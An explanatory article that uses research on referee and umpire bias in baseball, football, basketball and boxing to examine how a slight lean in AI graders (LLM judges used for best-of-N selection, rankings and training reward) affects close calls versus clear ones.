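# Biased graders and close calls: what sports officiating data shows, and what it implies for AI graders

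## What is a biased grader, and why study referees to understand one?

A grader is any person or system whose judgment decides or scores a contest, such as a referee, an umpire, a member of a judging panel, or an AI model that marks other models' work. A biased grader consistently favors one side for reasons unrelated to merit. Suppose a language model has to pick the better of two chatbots' answers to the same question. Answer A deserves 80 points out of 100 and answer B deserves 81, but the grader slightly prefers the chatbot that wrote A and gives it two extra points. A scores 82 and wins. If B had deserved 90, the same bias would not have changed the result, because A would still have lost by eight points. Sports officials make thousands of such decisions a season, and their record gives some idea of what to look for in AI graders.

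The bias in this example is the two points, and it need not be deliberate. O'Brien and Mangan (2021), in *The Issue of Unconscious Bias in Referee Decisions*, describe it as a subconscious habit of giving too much weight to some information and too little to other information. Noise is error that favours nobody on average. On a second reading the same grader might give A 78 and B 83, and on a third, A 83 and B 78. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, deal with noise by having a language model score each response several times and averaging the scores. Averaging does little about bias, since a preference that adds two points on every reading also adds two points to the average.

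A comparison like 80 against 81 is a near-tie because the two sides differ so little in merit that either verdict would look reasonable. The verdict for A is a flip, meaning that an unbiased grader with the same information would have decided the other way. A flip differs from a mistake, since an umpire with a blocked view can get a call wrong without leaning toward anybody, and a lean can occasionally push a misinformed grader into the right answer. Discretion is the range of decisions a grader can make without plainly breaking the rules or the facts. Preferring A to an 81-point rival falls within that range, but preferring A to a 90-point rival would need an explanation.

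### AI graders and what people use them for

An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares answers. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM (large language model) judge". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted an AI grader because open-ended questions have no answer key and human ratings are slow and expensive. GPT-4, the strongest grader they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

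In pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question with two answers and names the better one or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. In single-answer (or pointwise) scoring, the grader sees one answer and gives it a mark. Each format has a drawback. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, as Zheng and colleagues note, so twenty chatbots make 190 pairs. Single-answer scoring may miss a subtle difference between two particular answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and found that coarse single-answer scores left 67% of the pairs tied. Some ties therefore come from the marking scale rather than from the answers.

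The most direct use of an AI grader is to choose one answer out of several. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several candidate answers, the grader scores them, and the user receives only the winner. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports an experiment with 4 to 40 candidates per question, in which a separate model marked the grader's picks. The picked answers beat a single unselected answer by 7.8 points on average with four candidates and by 17.2 points with forty. A larger pool has a better winner, but its top few answers are also likely to be closer in quality, so the choice depends more on any preference the grader has.

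Developers also use AI graders to rank whole systems. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, to compare chatbots this way. Each verdict matters little because the ranking comes from adding up many of them.

AI graders also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common way to get that reward from a grader. The developer writes a criterion and gives it a weight *w*. The grader reads the question, the output and the criterion, and answers "True" or "False". The reward is *w* for "True" and zero for "False". A slight bias in the grader can therefore decide whether an output that only just meets the criterion earns the full reward or none. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that graders also affect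 training less directly, by filtering preference data. This data consists of answers and a record of which one was better, and other models later learn from it.

### Why sport is a good place to measure bias

To show that a grader is biased, one needs some idea of what the right verdicts were, and in most fields nobody has that. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied American asylum judges and baseball umpires. Courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, which helps statistical analysis, but the researchers could not tell whether any individual asylum decision was correct. They could check the umpires' calls because cameras in every major-league stadium had recorded where each pitch went, to within a square centimetre.

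Sports officials also repeat the same decision on a scale that few other fields match. The baseball data of Chen and colleagues covers about 3.5 million pitches from the 2008 to 2012 seasons. The analysis used the roughly 1.5 million that required an umpire's decision, made by 127 umpires across 12,564 games. That is an average of nearly 12,000 decisions per umpire, enough to detect a bias far too small for any spectator to notice.

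In *Referee Bias*, a survey of the research, Dohmen and Sauermann (2015) add that the incentives of professional referees are known. Leagues monitor referees and pay them to be impartial. Pay and supervision differ between countries and over time, so researchers can look for the effect of each. Crowds also differ, and each part of a crowd has an obvious interest in the outcome.

How leagues assign officials to matches also matters. If a league always sent its strictest referee to the roughest matches, we could learn little about the referee from a high penalty count. Many leagues rotate officials with little regard to which teams are playing, so assignment is close enough to random for fair comparisons between officials. This approximation fails in places. O'Brien and Mangan acknowledge that in Australian rugby league the match-up may influence who is appointed. Butler, Butler and Singleton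 (2025), in *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, studied the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, where the organisers pick elite referees and assign them so that no official shares a nationality with either team.

### The strike zone

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball to a batter, who stands beside home plate, a 17-inch-wide slab set in the ground. If the batter does not swing, the umpire behind the plate must call the pitch either a strike, which counts against the batter, or a ball, which counts in the batter's favour. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. Pitches that the umpire decides this way are known as "called pitches".

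The call is supposed to depend only on whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Major League Baseball's *Strike Zone* defines this as the space above the plate from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants. Only part of the ball has to cross part of the plate within those limits. Umpires may not move the borders, but they must use their "best judgment" about where a fast-moving ball went. Chen and colleagues class a pitch as ambiguous if it passes within 1.5 inches (about half the width of a baseball) of the edge of the zone, inside or outside, and as obvious if it passes within 3 inches of the centre or at least 6 inches outside the edge.

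Even a camera needs a definition of the strike zone, and that definition recently changed. For the 2026 season, MLB (2026) introduced a system that lets teams challenge calls, along with a strictly rectangular zone that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The zone umpires had been enforcing was rounder and ran from 24.2% to 55.6%. For a six-foot batter, the two zones differ by about an inch and a half at the top and two inches at the bottom, which is as large as the margin that makes a pitch ambiguous. Baseball Savant (2026), the league's public data site, measured the zone at the front of the plate and by the batter's stance until 2025, and now measures it at the middle of the plate and by the batter's height. A pitch near the edge can be a correct strike under one definition and a wrong one under the other, while pitches down the middle are strikes under both.

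### Stoppage time

A football (soccer) match has two 45-minute halves. The clock does not stop when play does, so the referee adds time at the end of each half, known as stoppage time, added time or injury time. Butler and colleagues trace the practice to a rule change in 1891, after teams had tried to run down the clock. The current law, as published by England's Football Association in *The Duration of the Match* (2026), lists what the referee should make up for, including substitutions, injuries, time-wasting, disciplinary sanctions, video reviews, goal celebrations and "any other cause". Near the end of each half, another official shows the crowd the minimum number of minutes to be added, a custom that dates from the 1998 World Cup. The referee may add more than that minimum but not less.

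The law gives no formula for converting interruptions into seconds of added time. Many referees do not track how long play has stopped, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?*, a general-audience article on the research. Dohmen and Sauermann observe that because the total is the sum of many short delays, a casual spectator can hardly tell how much time the referee should have added, and that this makes bias hard to prove from the stands.

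Baseball umpires have discretion because their eyesight is limited, and a camera can settle afterwards what the call should have been. In football, the rules give referees discretion over stoppage time, and camera footage can't show the correct amount. Researchers have to estimate how much time the interruptions justified, then check whether matches with similar interruptions ended at different times depending on who stood to gain.

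### Two meanings of "marginal"

Writers on officiating use "marginal" and "close" for two different situations. A close call is a single decision where the evidence is ambiguous, such as a pitch at the edge of the strike zone. A close contest is a match whose result is still open, so one decision may settle it. Dohmen and Sauermann, for example, count a football match as close when the home team is one goal ahead or one goal behind.

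How close a call is and how much it matters to the game are separate things. A pitch half an inch off the plate is a close call even when one team leads by ten runs, and a pitch through the middle of the zone is a clear call even when the score is tied in the last inning. Chen and colleagues use baseball data to measure the two separately. They record the location of each pitch and an index of how much the moment matters, given the inning, the score, the outs and the runners on base.

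The separation is harder to see with stoppage time. *Are You Blind, Ref?* gives the example of a hypothetical referee in Madrid who, as the ninety minutes run out, estimates that play has stopped for three minutes, give or take a minute or two. Real Madrid lead by three goals in one version, trail by one in another, and lead by one in the last. The evidence about lost time is equally vague in all three, so the call is equally close, but the versions differ in how much an extra minute is worth and to which team.

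Close calls and close contests would encourage bias for different reasons. When the evidence for a call is ambiguous, a biased grader can favor one side without making an obvious error. When the result of a contest is undecided, the grader has a motive to favor one side, or faces pressure from people who do. Evidence that graders are biased in close contests is therefore not enough to show that they are biased on close calls.

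For AI graders, the equivalent of a close call in sports is a near-tie between two answers. A close contest has an equivalent only when verdicts are combined into a result, such as a ranking in which two systems are almost level and a few more wins would reverse their order. A grader that supplies training reward makes a long series of close calls, but they don't produce a final score.

### The claim to be tested

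The claim is that a grader's bias affects close cases but not clear ones. O'Brien and Mangan express a similar expectation in their study of Australian rugby league. Some penalties are obvious, but many depend on the referee's interpretation, and they expect that unconscious bias is likely to emerge in those.

The claim that bias shows up in close calls can mean two things. The first is that a small, constant bias changes only close verdicts, which is nearly true by arithmetic. The grader in the opening example adds two points to every answer by its favoured author, but this flips only near-ties because two points cannot overturn a gap of ten. The stronger version is that the bias itself varies, and the grader is partial only when the facts are unclear. The two are hard to tell apart in a record of strikes and balls, which shows only the verdicts. Numerical scores can separate them, since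 a constant bias would also show up in the winning margins of clear cases.

If either version holds, such a grader can still do damage even though the two sides of a near-tie are almost equally good, because it breaks every near-tie the same way. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* argues that an AI grader with a pairwise agreement rate of just 60% is harmless as long as it only breaks ties among answers that are already admissible, and becomes dangerous once it can overrule a correct consensus. That seems right if the grader's errors are random, since they will sometimes help one side and sometimes the other.

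## Do officials favour one side mainly on calls that could go either way?

Baseball allows the cleanest comparison between close and clear calls, although the best-measured bias there favours neither team. Chen and colleagues tested whether umpires are less likely to call a strike when they have just called one. They controlled for where each pitch crossed the plate, how it moved, and the count (the number of balls and strikes the batter already has). When one called pitch directly followed another, a strike on the first made a strike on the second 1.5 percentage points less likely. The drop was 3.5 points for ambiguous pitches, those within 1.5 inches of the zone's edge, and 0.2 points for obvious ones.

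Umpires got 60% of the ambiguous pitches right and 99% of the obvious ones. An impartial umpire would also misjudge many pitches near the edge of the strike zone, so the 60% figure alone does not show bias. A tendency to err against the previous call does suggest bias, because an impartial umpire would not have it.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other result more likely next time. An umpire with this belief expects a ball after a strike. The umpire can see that a pitch through the middle of the zone is a strike, but relies more on the expectation when a pitch passes near the edge and is harder to judge by eye.

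A habit of alternating calls helps the batter after a strike and the pitcher after a ball, and the teams swap roles every half-inning. So the study shows that a bias can affect ambiguous calls, but not that umpires favour one team. Umpires also don't seem to alternate to make up for bad calls. NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy*, a summary of the research, reports that they were, if anything, less likely to switch to the opposite call on the next pitch after a wrong call than after a right one.

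### Is there any bias on clear calls?

The 0.2-point drop on obvious pitches is tiny, but more than five times its standard error (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop on ambiguous pitches is about fifteen times as large. A constant bias would produce much the same pattern, as a rough calculation shows, so the difference does not establish that umpires become almost impartial once the facts are clear.

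When the chance of a strike call drops from 50% to 46.5%, the odds fall by about 13%. On a pitch well outside the zone, which umpires wrongly call a strike 0.8% of the time, the same cut in the odds would lower that rate to about 0.7%, a drop of 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured a drop about twice that large on obvious pitches. This calculation is too crude to show that the bias is stronger on obvious pitches, but it gives no sign that the bias is weaker there. For this bias at least, a constant lean is enough to explain why the drop is larger on close pitches.

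### Who decides which calls are close?

A comparison of close and clear calls can mislead if the officials' own errors determine which calls count as close. If a researcher defined ambiguous pitches as those that umpires often get wrong, bias would move pitches into the ambiguous group by causing more wrong calls, and the researcher would find a lot of bias there. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they classify pitches only by where the cameras located them.

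In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels (2014) used more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011 to estimate how often umpires call a strike at each location. They compared a map for pitches thrown when the batter had two strikes with a map for pitches thrown when the batter had fewer. The maps agreed in the middle of the zone and far outside it, but along the border the chance of a strike was as much as 19 percentage points lower when the batter already had two. The border is about a foot wide, measured as the distance over which the chance of a strike falls from 90% to 10%.

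They then estimated the size of each bias as a single number, and for this they used the umpires' own behaviour to decide which pitches were close. If *p* is the share of strikes that an umpire calls at a given location in neutral situations, each pitch received the weight

1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|.

Pitches that umpires call strikes half the time have a weight of 1, and pitches they always call the same way have a weight of 0. By this measure, umpires called a strike on only 31% of borderline pitches when the batter already had two strikes, compared with 50% in neutral situations. The weighting builds in the assumption that bias disappears on clear calls, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The maps are better evidence because they don't depend on the weights, although an effect of 0.2 points could easily be too small to see on a map.

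The camera-based definition also has a weakness, because umpires do not enforce the official zone. In *Called Strikes*, Albert (2023) modelled the zone that umpires actually call and found that it extends a few inches past the official edge on the side away from the batter. A pitch an inch off the outside edge is therefore ambiguous by the camera's measure even if most umpires would call it a strike without much hesitation. Because some "ambiguous" pitches are fairly clear to umpires, the contrast between ambiguous and obvious pitches probably looks smaller than it is. Part of the 40% error rate on ambiguous pitches also comes from umpires using a different zone from the official one.

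The two studies also disagree about the size of the effect. Green and Daniels estimate that a called strike lowers the chance of another by 17 percentage points on a borderline pitch, about five times Chen and colleagues' figure for ambiguous pitches. One likely reason is that Green and Daniels' estimate applies to pitches that an umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike, while Chen and colleagues average over a band three inches wide. Another is that Chen and colleagues allowed for every possible count, while Green and Daniels singled out only counts with two strikes or three balls. A called strike always changes the count, so some of the 17 points may be an effect of the count.

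The effect of the count is large, but it may not be a bias. The zone that umpires enforce against a batter with no balls and two strikes is only about two-thirds the size of the zone with three balls and no strikes, according to research quoted by Gelman (2016). A common explanation is that umpires are reluctant to end a batter's turn. Guy Molyneux offers another in Baseball Prospectus. Pitchers with a two-strike lead usually throw outside the zone, hoping the batter will swing, and batters in that position swing at anything close. If the batter lets the pitch go, it was probably a ball, so an umpire who could not quite see where it went will be right more often by guessing "ball".

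On this account, umpires lean one way on close calls because it makes them more accurate. Under the rules, only location matters, but an umpire who is unsure of the location has to rely on something else. This defence does not work for the habit of alternating calls, because Chen and colleagues found that pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike. An umpire who expects a ball then is guessing in the wrong direction.

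### Home teams and star pitchers

Favouritism usually means leaning toward particular people or teams. An umpire might favour the home side, a famous player or, as some studies suggest, a pitcher of the umpire's own ethnicity. Tobias Moskowitz, who co-wrote the gambler's fallacy study, and the journalist Jon Wertheim made the best-known case for home bias in their 2011 book *Scorecasting*. They argued that officials are the main reason home teams win more often than visitors, and gave the calling of balls and strikes as a leading example.

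Analysts who used pitch-tracking data found a bias in the same direction, but a modest one. The Hardball Times' *The strike zone advantage for the home team* cites two estimates. John Walsh found that the zone was about 2.5% smaller when the visiting team was pitching, and Jesse-Douglas Mathewson put the home pitchers' advantage at about 2.4%. For a zone two feet wide and 20 inches high, a 2.5% change in area means moving every edge by about a seventh of an inch. The same article reports that, across 2.6 million pitches since 2007, umpires called strikes on pitches outside the zone 0.44 percentage points more often when the home team was pitching, and called balls on pitches inside it 0.72 percentage points less often.

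Jerry Kim and Brayden King studied about 780,000 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 seasons. According to The Society Pages' *Umpires and Expectation Bias* (2014), umpires made the wrong call on roughly one pitch in seven. They called strikes on 13.3% of home pitchers' pitches outside the zone and 12.6% of visiting pitchers'. The count had a much larger effect than this home bias, though the home bias always favours the same team. Umpires called strikes on 18.6% of pitches outside the zone when the count was three balls and no strikes, but on only 7.3% when it was no balls and two strikes.

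Pitches outside the zone range from near misses to pitches in the dirt. If home pitchers missed by slightly less than visiting pitchers on average, even an impartial umpire would give them more undeserved strikes. Albert therefore compared pitches within narrow bands, 0.2 feet wide, centred on each edge of the zone. Using 2022 data, he compared home and visiting pitchers at each edge, separately for each combination of left-handed and right-handed pitchers and batters. All sixteen comparisons favoured the home team, by 0.31 to 1.53 points, with an average of about 0.9.

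Catchers might explain some of the gap too. A skilled catcher "frames" a pitch by receiving it smoothly and moving the glove toward the middle, so that a ball looks like a strike. The Hardball Times' *Searching for home field advantage with PITCHf/x* examined pitches from 2012 that missed the zone by up to three inches. At Yankee Stadium, the Yankees' pitchers got strikes on 31.1% of them and visiting pitchers on 23.2%, but in Seattle the home team's rate was almost ten percentage points lower than its visitors'. The Yankees had one of the best framers in the league, while Seattle's catchers weren't known for framing.

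To separate framing from bias, the article used each team's road results to estimate its catchers' ability. This adjustment changed individual teams' gaps a great deal, but the league average stayed at 0.9 points. That is expected, because good framers play about as many games away as at home, so their skill largely cancels out across the league. Framing could explain the average gap only if catchers did it better in their own stadium. A single team's home gap is therefore weak evidence about umpires, but the league-wide gap is harder to attribute to the players. The league-wide gap is also small, at about 11 extra strikes per team over the season.

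None of this shows directly that home bias is concentrated on close calls. Albert's table covers only the edges of the zone, and the study of the 2012 season covers only near misses, so neither includes obvious pitches for comparison. Umpires' high accuracy on obvious pitches does not rule out home bias there. If they get 99.2% of those pitches right and all the errors help the home team, the gap between home and visiting teams could reach about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap at the edges.

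A bias of constant strength would affect calls on obvious pitches much less than calls on borderline ones. If it added 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a strike on a borderline pitch, it would add only about 0.03 points on an obvious one. Five seasons of called pitches, the amount Chen and colleagues had, include roughly 570,000 obvious ones. Even with that many, a difference of 0.03 points would be hard to tell from chance, so the data would look much the same whether umpires were slightly biased on obvious pitches or not biased on them at all.

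Star pitchers appear to get favourable treatment as well. Kim and King found that umpires were more likely to make favourable errors for pitchers who had been All-Stars, especially those with a reputation for accuracy. The sociologist Jay Livingston, who wrote the Society Pages article, suggests that umpires see what they expect to see. Again, the explanation may be that accurate pitchers miss the strike zone by less. Albert's results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect, because he compared each pitcher's strikes with the number predicted from the locations of his pitches. Between 2015 and 2021, Dallas Keuchel received 289 more strikes than predicted and Zack Greinke 237 more, and both exceeded the prediction in every season. Their catchers and the types of pitch they throw could still account for part of the surplus.

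Molyneux argues that an umpire who takes the count into account is making a sensible guess, and the same may be true of one who expects accuracy from an accurate pitcher. Guessing this way makes the umpire more accurate over many pitches, but it still gives a famous pitcher strikes that an unknown one would not get for the same throw. Knowing that a team is at home gives an umpire much less reason to expect a strike, so the home gap is better evidence of favouritism.

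### Turnovers in basketball

Basketball has no equivalent of the strike zone, and cameras can't settle exactly how much contact makes a foul. Differences between home and visiting teams' statistics can also come from either refereeing or play. Hess (2011) found that home teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) had 3.1% fewer turnovers (losses of the ball before a shot) than visitors, 1.6% more steals, and 4.0% more offensive rebounds (recoveries of their own missed shots). Referees have little influence on who catches a rebound, so home teams probably play somewhat better.

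*Subperfect Game* (Price, Remer and Stone, 2012) allows for this by comparing different types of turnover. Some depend heavily on the referee. A team loses the ball for travelling (moving illegally with the ball) or an offensive foul (illegal contact by an attacking player) only if the referee calls it. Other turnovers, such as a pass thrown straight to an opponent, need little judgment from the referee.

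As an illustration, suppose that visiting teams average ten turnovers of each type per game, while home teams average 9.5 of the type that needs little judgment from the referee and 9 of the type that needs a lot. The gap on the first type suggests that better play at home saves half a turnover. If better play saves the same amount on the second type, the remaining half turnover must come from the referee. The design depends on this subtraction, which uses the low-discretion turnovers as a control group for the players' behaviour.

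Using this method, Price and colleagues found that referees favoured home teams and teams that were behind in a game or a playoff series. According to The New Republic's *Are Basketball Referees Biased?*, their data covered regular-season and playoff games from 2002 to 2008. They also looked at fouls, but considered that evidence "only suggestive". Slow Boring's *How NBA Twitter fixed basketball’s bad officiating* puts the home team's edge in discretionary turnovers at 11%.

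The method assumes that playing at home affects both types of turnover equally, apart from any effect on the referee. That may be false, because teams might attack the basket more often at home, which would risk more offensive fouls without necessarily leading to more bad passes. AIP's *The Subtle Biases That Influence Home-Court Advantage* describes a study by Austin Harris and Paul Roebber, which found that home teams tend to make more two-point shots and free throws. Two-point shots happen closer to the basket and involve more contact. If home teams do attack more aggressively, the method would underestimate the referees' bias toward them.

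Players may also behave differently because they expect the referee to be biased. A home player who expects lenient calls can risk driving harder at the basket, and a visitor who expects strict ones may hold back. The number of violations then reflects both the bias and the players' adjustment to it. If visitors avoid risky moves, they will commit fewer violations, and the records will show less bias than there is.

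When Price and colleagues subtract the home advantage in low-discretion turnovers, they also subtract any bias that referees show on those turnovers. They can therefore find that bias is greater where referees have more discretion, but not whether it is zero elsewhere. The two types of turnover also don't correspond exactly to close and clear calls. A player who takes five steps without bouncing the ball has obviously travelled, yet the violation counts as discretionary because travelling usually requires judgment. The researchers sorted calls by type before looking at whether any particular call was correct. This keeps the referees' errors out of the definition but leaves plenty of clear calls in the high-discretion group.

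### Knockouts and points decisions in boxing

Boxing results depend on the officials to different degrees. In a knockout, one boxer goes down and fails to get up before a count of ten. In a technical knockout, the referee stops the fight, usually because a boxer can no longer defend himself. If neither happens, the match goes to a points decision, in which the officials' total scores across the rounds determine the winner.

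In *Do judges enhance home advantage in European championship boxing?*, Balmer, Nevill and Lane (2005) estimated that a local boxer facing an equally good opponent had a 57% chance of winning if the bout ended in a knockout, 66% if it ended in a technical knockout, and 74% if it went to points. The home advantage was larger when officials had a greater role in the result. The local boxer's chance of winning was above 50% even in knockouts, which may reflect factors such as the visitor's travel or the crowd's effect on the boxers.

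This difference is much larger than the fraction of a percentage point in baseball, but the baseball figure is for a single pitch among hundreds in a game, whereas a points decision settles the whole bout. A slight preference in each of twelve rounds could add up to a large advantage in the final result.

Points decisions also include one-sided bouts, in which one boxer wins almost every round without knocking the other out. If judges favoured the local boxer only when the bout could reasonably go either way, the extra home advantage in points decisions should shrink when one boxer was clearly better. Balmer and colleagues found that this extra advantage was consistent across differences in the boxers' quality. That fits a constant bias better than one limited to even contests, although they measured quality before the bout, and boxers who seem mismatched beforehand can still have a close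 fight.

The difference between knockouts and points decisions varied from period to period, and the researchers could adjust properly for the boxers' quality only in the more recent data. How a bout ends also depends on how the boxers choose to fight. A visitor who distrusts the judges has a reason to take risks for a knockout, while a local who trusts them can box safely and wait for the scores. The bouts that reach the judges may therefore differ from those that end early, even when the boxers are equally good, and the 17-point gap between knockouts and points decisions may partly reflect that difference as well as the judges' bias.

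## Does favouritism grow when the match is close?

Pitches near the edge of the strike zone show what officials do when a call is unclear. Stoppage time in football is better for studying what they do when a match is undecided, because a home team wants more of it when trailing by one goal and less when leading by one.

Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005) used this contrast in *Favoritism under Social Pressure*, the study that most later work tries to confirm or correct. They examined 750 Spanish league matches, 268 of which had a one-goal margin. Referees added 1.88 minutes less stoppage time when the home team led by one goal than when it trailed by one. This gap did not appear when the margin was two goals, or at the end of the first half, when half the match was still to be played.

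These comparisons help show whether an official's lean is constant or varies with the situation, which the baseball data left open. Stoppage time is a quantity, so a referee with a constant lean towards the home team would shorten it by the same amount whether that team led 2–0 or 1–0. The Spanish referees did not, which suggests that their favouritism depended on the score. With so few matches, though, a small gap at two-goal margins could have gone unnoticed.

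The matches came from the 1994–95 and 1998–99 seasons, and between those seasons the league raised the points for a win from two to three. A leading home team that conceded a late equaliser lost one point before the change and two after it, while a trailing home team that equalised gained one point in both seasons. The bias grew after the change, as we would expect if referees respond to what the result is worth to the home side. The seasons also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of margins.

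The pattern is less consistent in other leagues. *Referee Bias in Professional Soccer*, a study of Colombian matches, found that referees added about a quarter of a minute when the home team trailed by one and ended play about half a minute early when it won by one. The extra time also appeared in first halves, where the Spanish data showed no such effect. For the German Bundesliga's 2022–23 season, *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* (2026) compared the time referees added with the time the rules required for interruptions. Referees added too little, falling short by an average of 1 minute 18 seconds when the margin was at most one goal and 3 minutes 16 seconds when it was larger. The shortfall was 3 minutes 36 seconds when the home team led by more than one goal, which the researchers interpreted as a slight home bias. If so, the bias appeared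 in matches the home team had practically won, where it was unlikely to affect the result.

### Why later studies found a smaller gap

Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024), in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, repeated the Spanish comparison on a much larger scale. Their data covers 18,118 matches over ten seasons in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the 6,667 matches used to compare one-goal margins, referees added 13 seconds more when the home team trailed than when it led. This gap is in the same direction as in the Spanish study but about an eighth of the size.

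The difference remains under better controls. Békés and colleagues had a timestamp for every pass, foul and throw-in, so they could estimate how long the ball had been out of play. They also adjusted for cards, substitutions and goals, and for how far up the pitch the losing team was passing, since a referee may let a last attack finish. With all these adjustments, the difference rose from 12.4 seconds to 13.4 seconds. They got a similar figure when they ran the Spanish study's main model on their own matches.

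Another possible explanation is the practice of announcing a minimum amount of stoppage time, which began at the 1998 World Cup and makes it harder for a referee to end a match early when the home team is leading. But the bias in Spain was larger in the season after that World Cup than it had been four years earlier. In Germany, Békés and colleagues estimate a gap of 16 seconds for 2011 to 2021, and they note that Dohmen estimated 20 seconds for 1992 to 2004, a period that includes years before and after the change. A referee's bias can also affect the minimum he announces. In *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations*, Morabito and Scoppa (2024) had the announced minutes for 10,673 close matches and found nearly the same results with these as with the minutes actually played.

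The German estimates hardly changed, so the puzzle is mostly about Spain in the 1990s. Békés and colleagues suggest that Spanish referees may have had less oversight then, but they have no data from the period to check this. Chance may also have played a part, because an estimate from 268 matches is much less precise than one from 6,667.

Butler and Butler, in *Fergie Time and the Allocation of Additional Time*, found no home favouritism in 1,515 English Premier League matches from 2009 to 2013. "Fergie time" is the extra time that referees supposedly gave Manchester United under their manager Alex Ferguson. The researchers found limited evidence that big clubs got more time, but not in close matches, which is the opposite of what the Spanish study would lead us to expect. Their sample was probably too small to exclude a gap of 13 seconds. If the share of one-goal margins was the same as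 in the five-league data, they had about 560 such matches, and scaling up the uncertainty in Békés and colleagues' estimate gives a standard error of about six seconds.

### Helping whichever team is behind

Morabito and Scoppa included matches that were level after 90 minutes, which a comparison of home leads with home deficits leaves out. They used 13,810 matches from the same five leagues between 2012 and 2024. After controlling for substitutions, injuries, cards, video reviews and the referee's own habits, they found that referees let play run 0.38 minutes longer when the home team trailed by one than when the score was level, and 0.16 minutes longer when the away team trailed by one. A referee who only wanted to please the home crowd would have ended the match sooner when the away team trailed.

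The difference between the two figures is 0.22 minutes, or 13 seconds, the same gap that Békés and colleagues found. In the newer study, any trailing team gets about ten extra seconds, and a trailing home team gets another 13. When the margin was two goals, referees tended to shorten the added time. Morabito and Scoppa conclude that referees give the losing team a chance to equalise because they want to be fair, or to look fair.

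That is a plausible reading of the ten seconds, but leading teams also waste time, which could explain part of the difference. Morabito and Scoppa counted interruptions without measuring how long each one lasted. If a leading team takes longer over its substitutions and goal kicks, a referee who applies the law correctly will add more time than in a level match. This is less of a problem for the home advantage, because Békés and colleagues estimated the time lost and found the same 13-second advantage.

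Morabito and Scoppa found a similar evening-out in penalties, using minute-by-minute commentary on 21,420 matches. Home teams received about 18 penalties per 100 matches. An earlier penalty for the home team lowered that rate by about 6, and an earlier penalty for the visitors raised it by about 4. Red and yellow cards followed the same pattern. In their model, a referee dislikes making mistakes and also dislikes favouring one team over the match as a whole. The referee gives the first penalty of the match if

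*p* > (φ + θ) / 2φ,

where *p* is the probability that the offence deserved a penalty, φ is the cost to the referee of a wrong decision, and θ is the cost of creating an imbalance between the teams. After a penalty to one team, the threshold for the other team falls to (φ − θ) / 2φ. If θ is a fifth of φ, the referee must be 60% sure to give the first penalty but only 40% sure to give one back. Compensation therefore changes only calls about which the referee is in real doubt.

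Players may cause some of this pattern, since a team that has just conceded a penalty has good reason to defend more carefully. Morabito and Scoppa describe an experiment by Plessner and Betsch that avoids this problem by using recorded scenes, in which the players could not react to the participants' earlier decisions. Referees and players watched 20 scenes, some with ambiguous fouls, in varied order. Participants who had already given a team a penalty were less likely to give it another and more likely to give one to its opponent. Baseball umpires, by contrast, showed no sign of making up for their wrong calls.

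There is little evidence that referees compensate more in close contests. Morabito and Scoppa found no significant difference between matches that bookmakers expected to be even and those with a clear favourite. However, the odds before kick-off only roughly predict how close a match will be.

A close score can also affect referees when there is no home team to help. Butler and colleagues timed both halves of every match at the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, where most teams play on neutral ground. Referees added more time in second halves than in first halves, even after adjustment for stoppages. At the World Cup, they also added more time at the end of matches when the score was close. According to the University of Stirling's *Football referees add unexplained additional time*, this added time fell by about a minute for each extra goal of margin. The European Championship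 showed no such effect. Longer stoppage time in close matches shows that referees respond to the score as well as the clock, but it is not in itself favouritism, since either team may be the one that needs a goal.

### Do crowds cause the home bias?

The Spanish study attributed the bias to the crowd. The bias was larger when attendance was higher, but smaller when the stadium was fuller, presumably because a full stadium holds more visiting supporters. But clubs that draw big crowds also differ from small clubs in many other ways, which could also explain the pattern. The pandemic allowed a cleaner test because leagues played hundreds of matches in empty stadiums.

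Most research on matches without spectators looks at fouls and cards. *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, a systematic review, reports that several studies found fewer fouls and yellow cards against away teams in these matches, while others found no change in bias. Araki and Morita (2021), in *Social pressure in football matches*, attribute referee bias in Japan's top two divisions to home supporters, though only 43 of their 768 matches had no spectators. In North American ice hockey, *The absence of fans removes the home advantage associated with penalties* found that home teams received fewer penalties than visitors when there was a crowd, but not when there wasn't.

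Cards and fouls are hard to interpret because they depend on the players as well as the referee. If visiting teams get fewer yellow cards in an empty stadium, the referee may have become more lenient, or the visitors may have committed fewer bad fouls. Crowds do affect players. Békés and colleagues cite research showing that African players performed better when the stadiums were closed. Stoppage time is easier to interpret because the referee sets it after most of the interruptions have happened, and researchers can count or time those interruptions.

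In laboratory experiments the players' behaviour cannot change, because everyone watches the same recording. *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* describes an experiment in which referees judged taped football challenges with or without crowd noise. The noise changed their decisions, and Morabito and Scoppa report that the changes favoured the home team. So crowd noise can influence a referee, but such experiments cannot measure how much of the bias in real matches comes from it.

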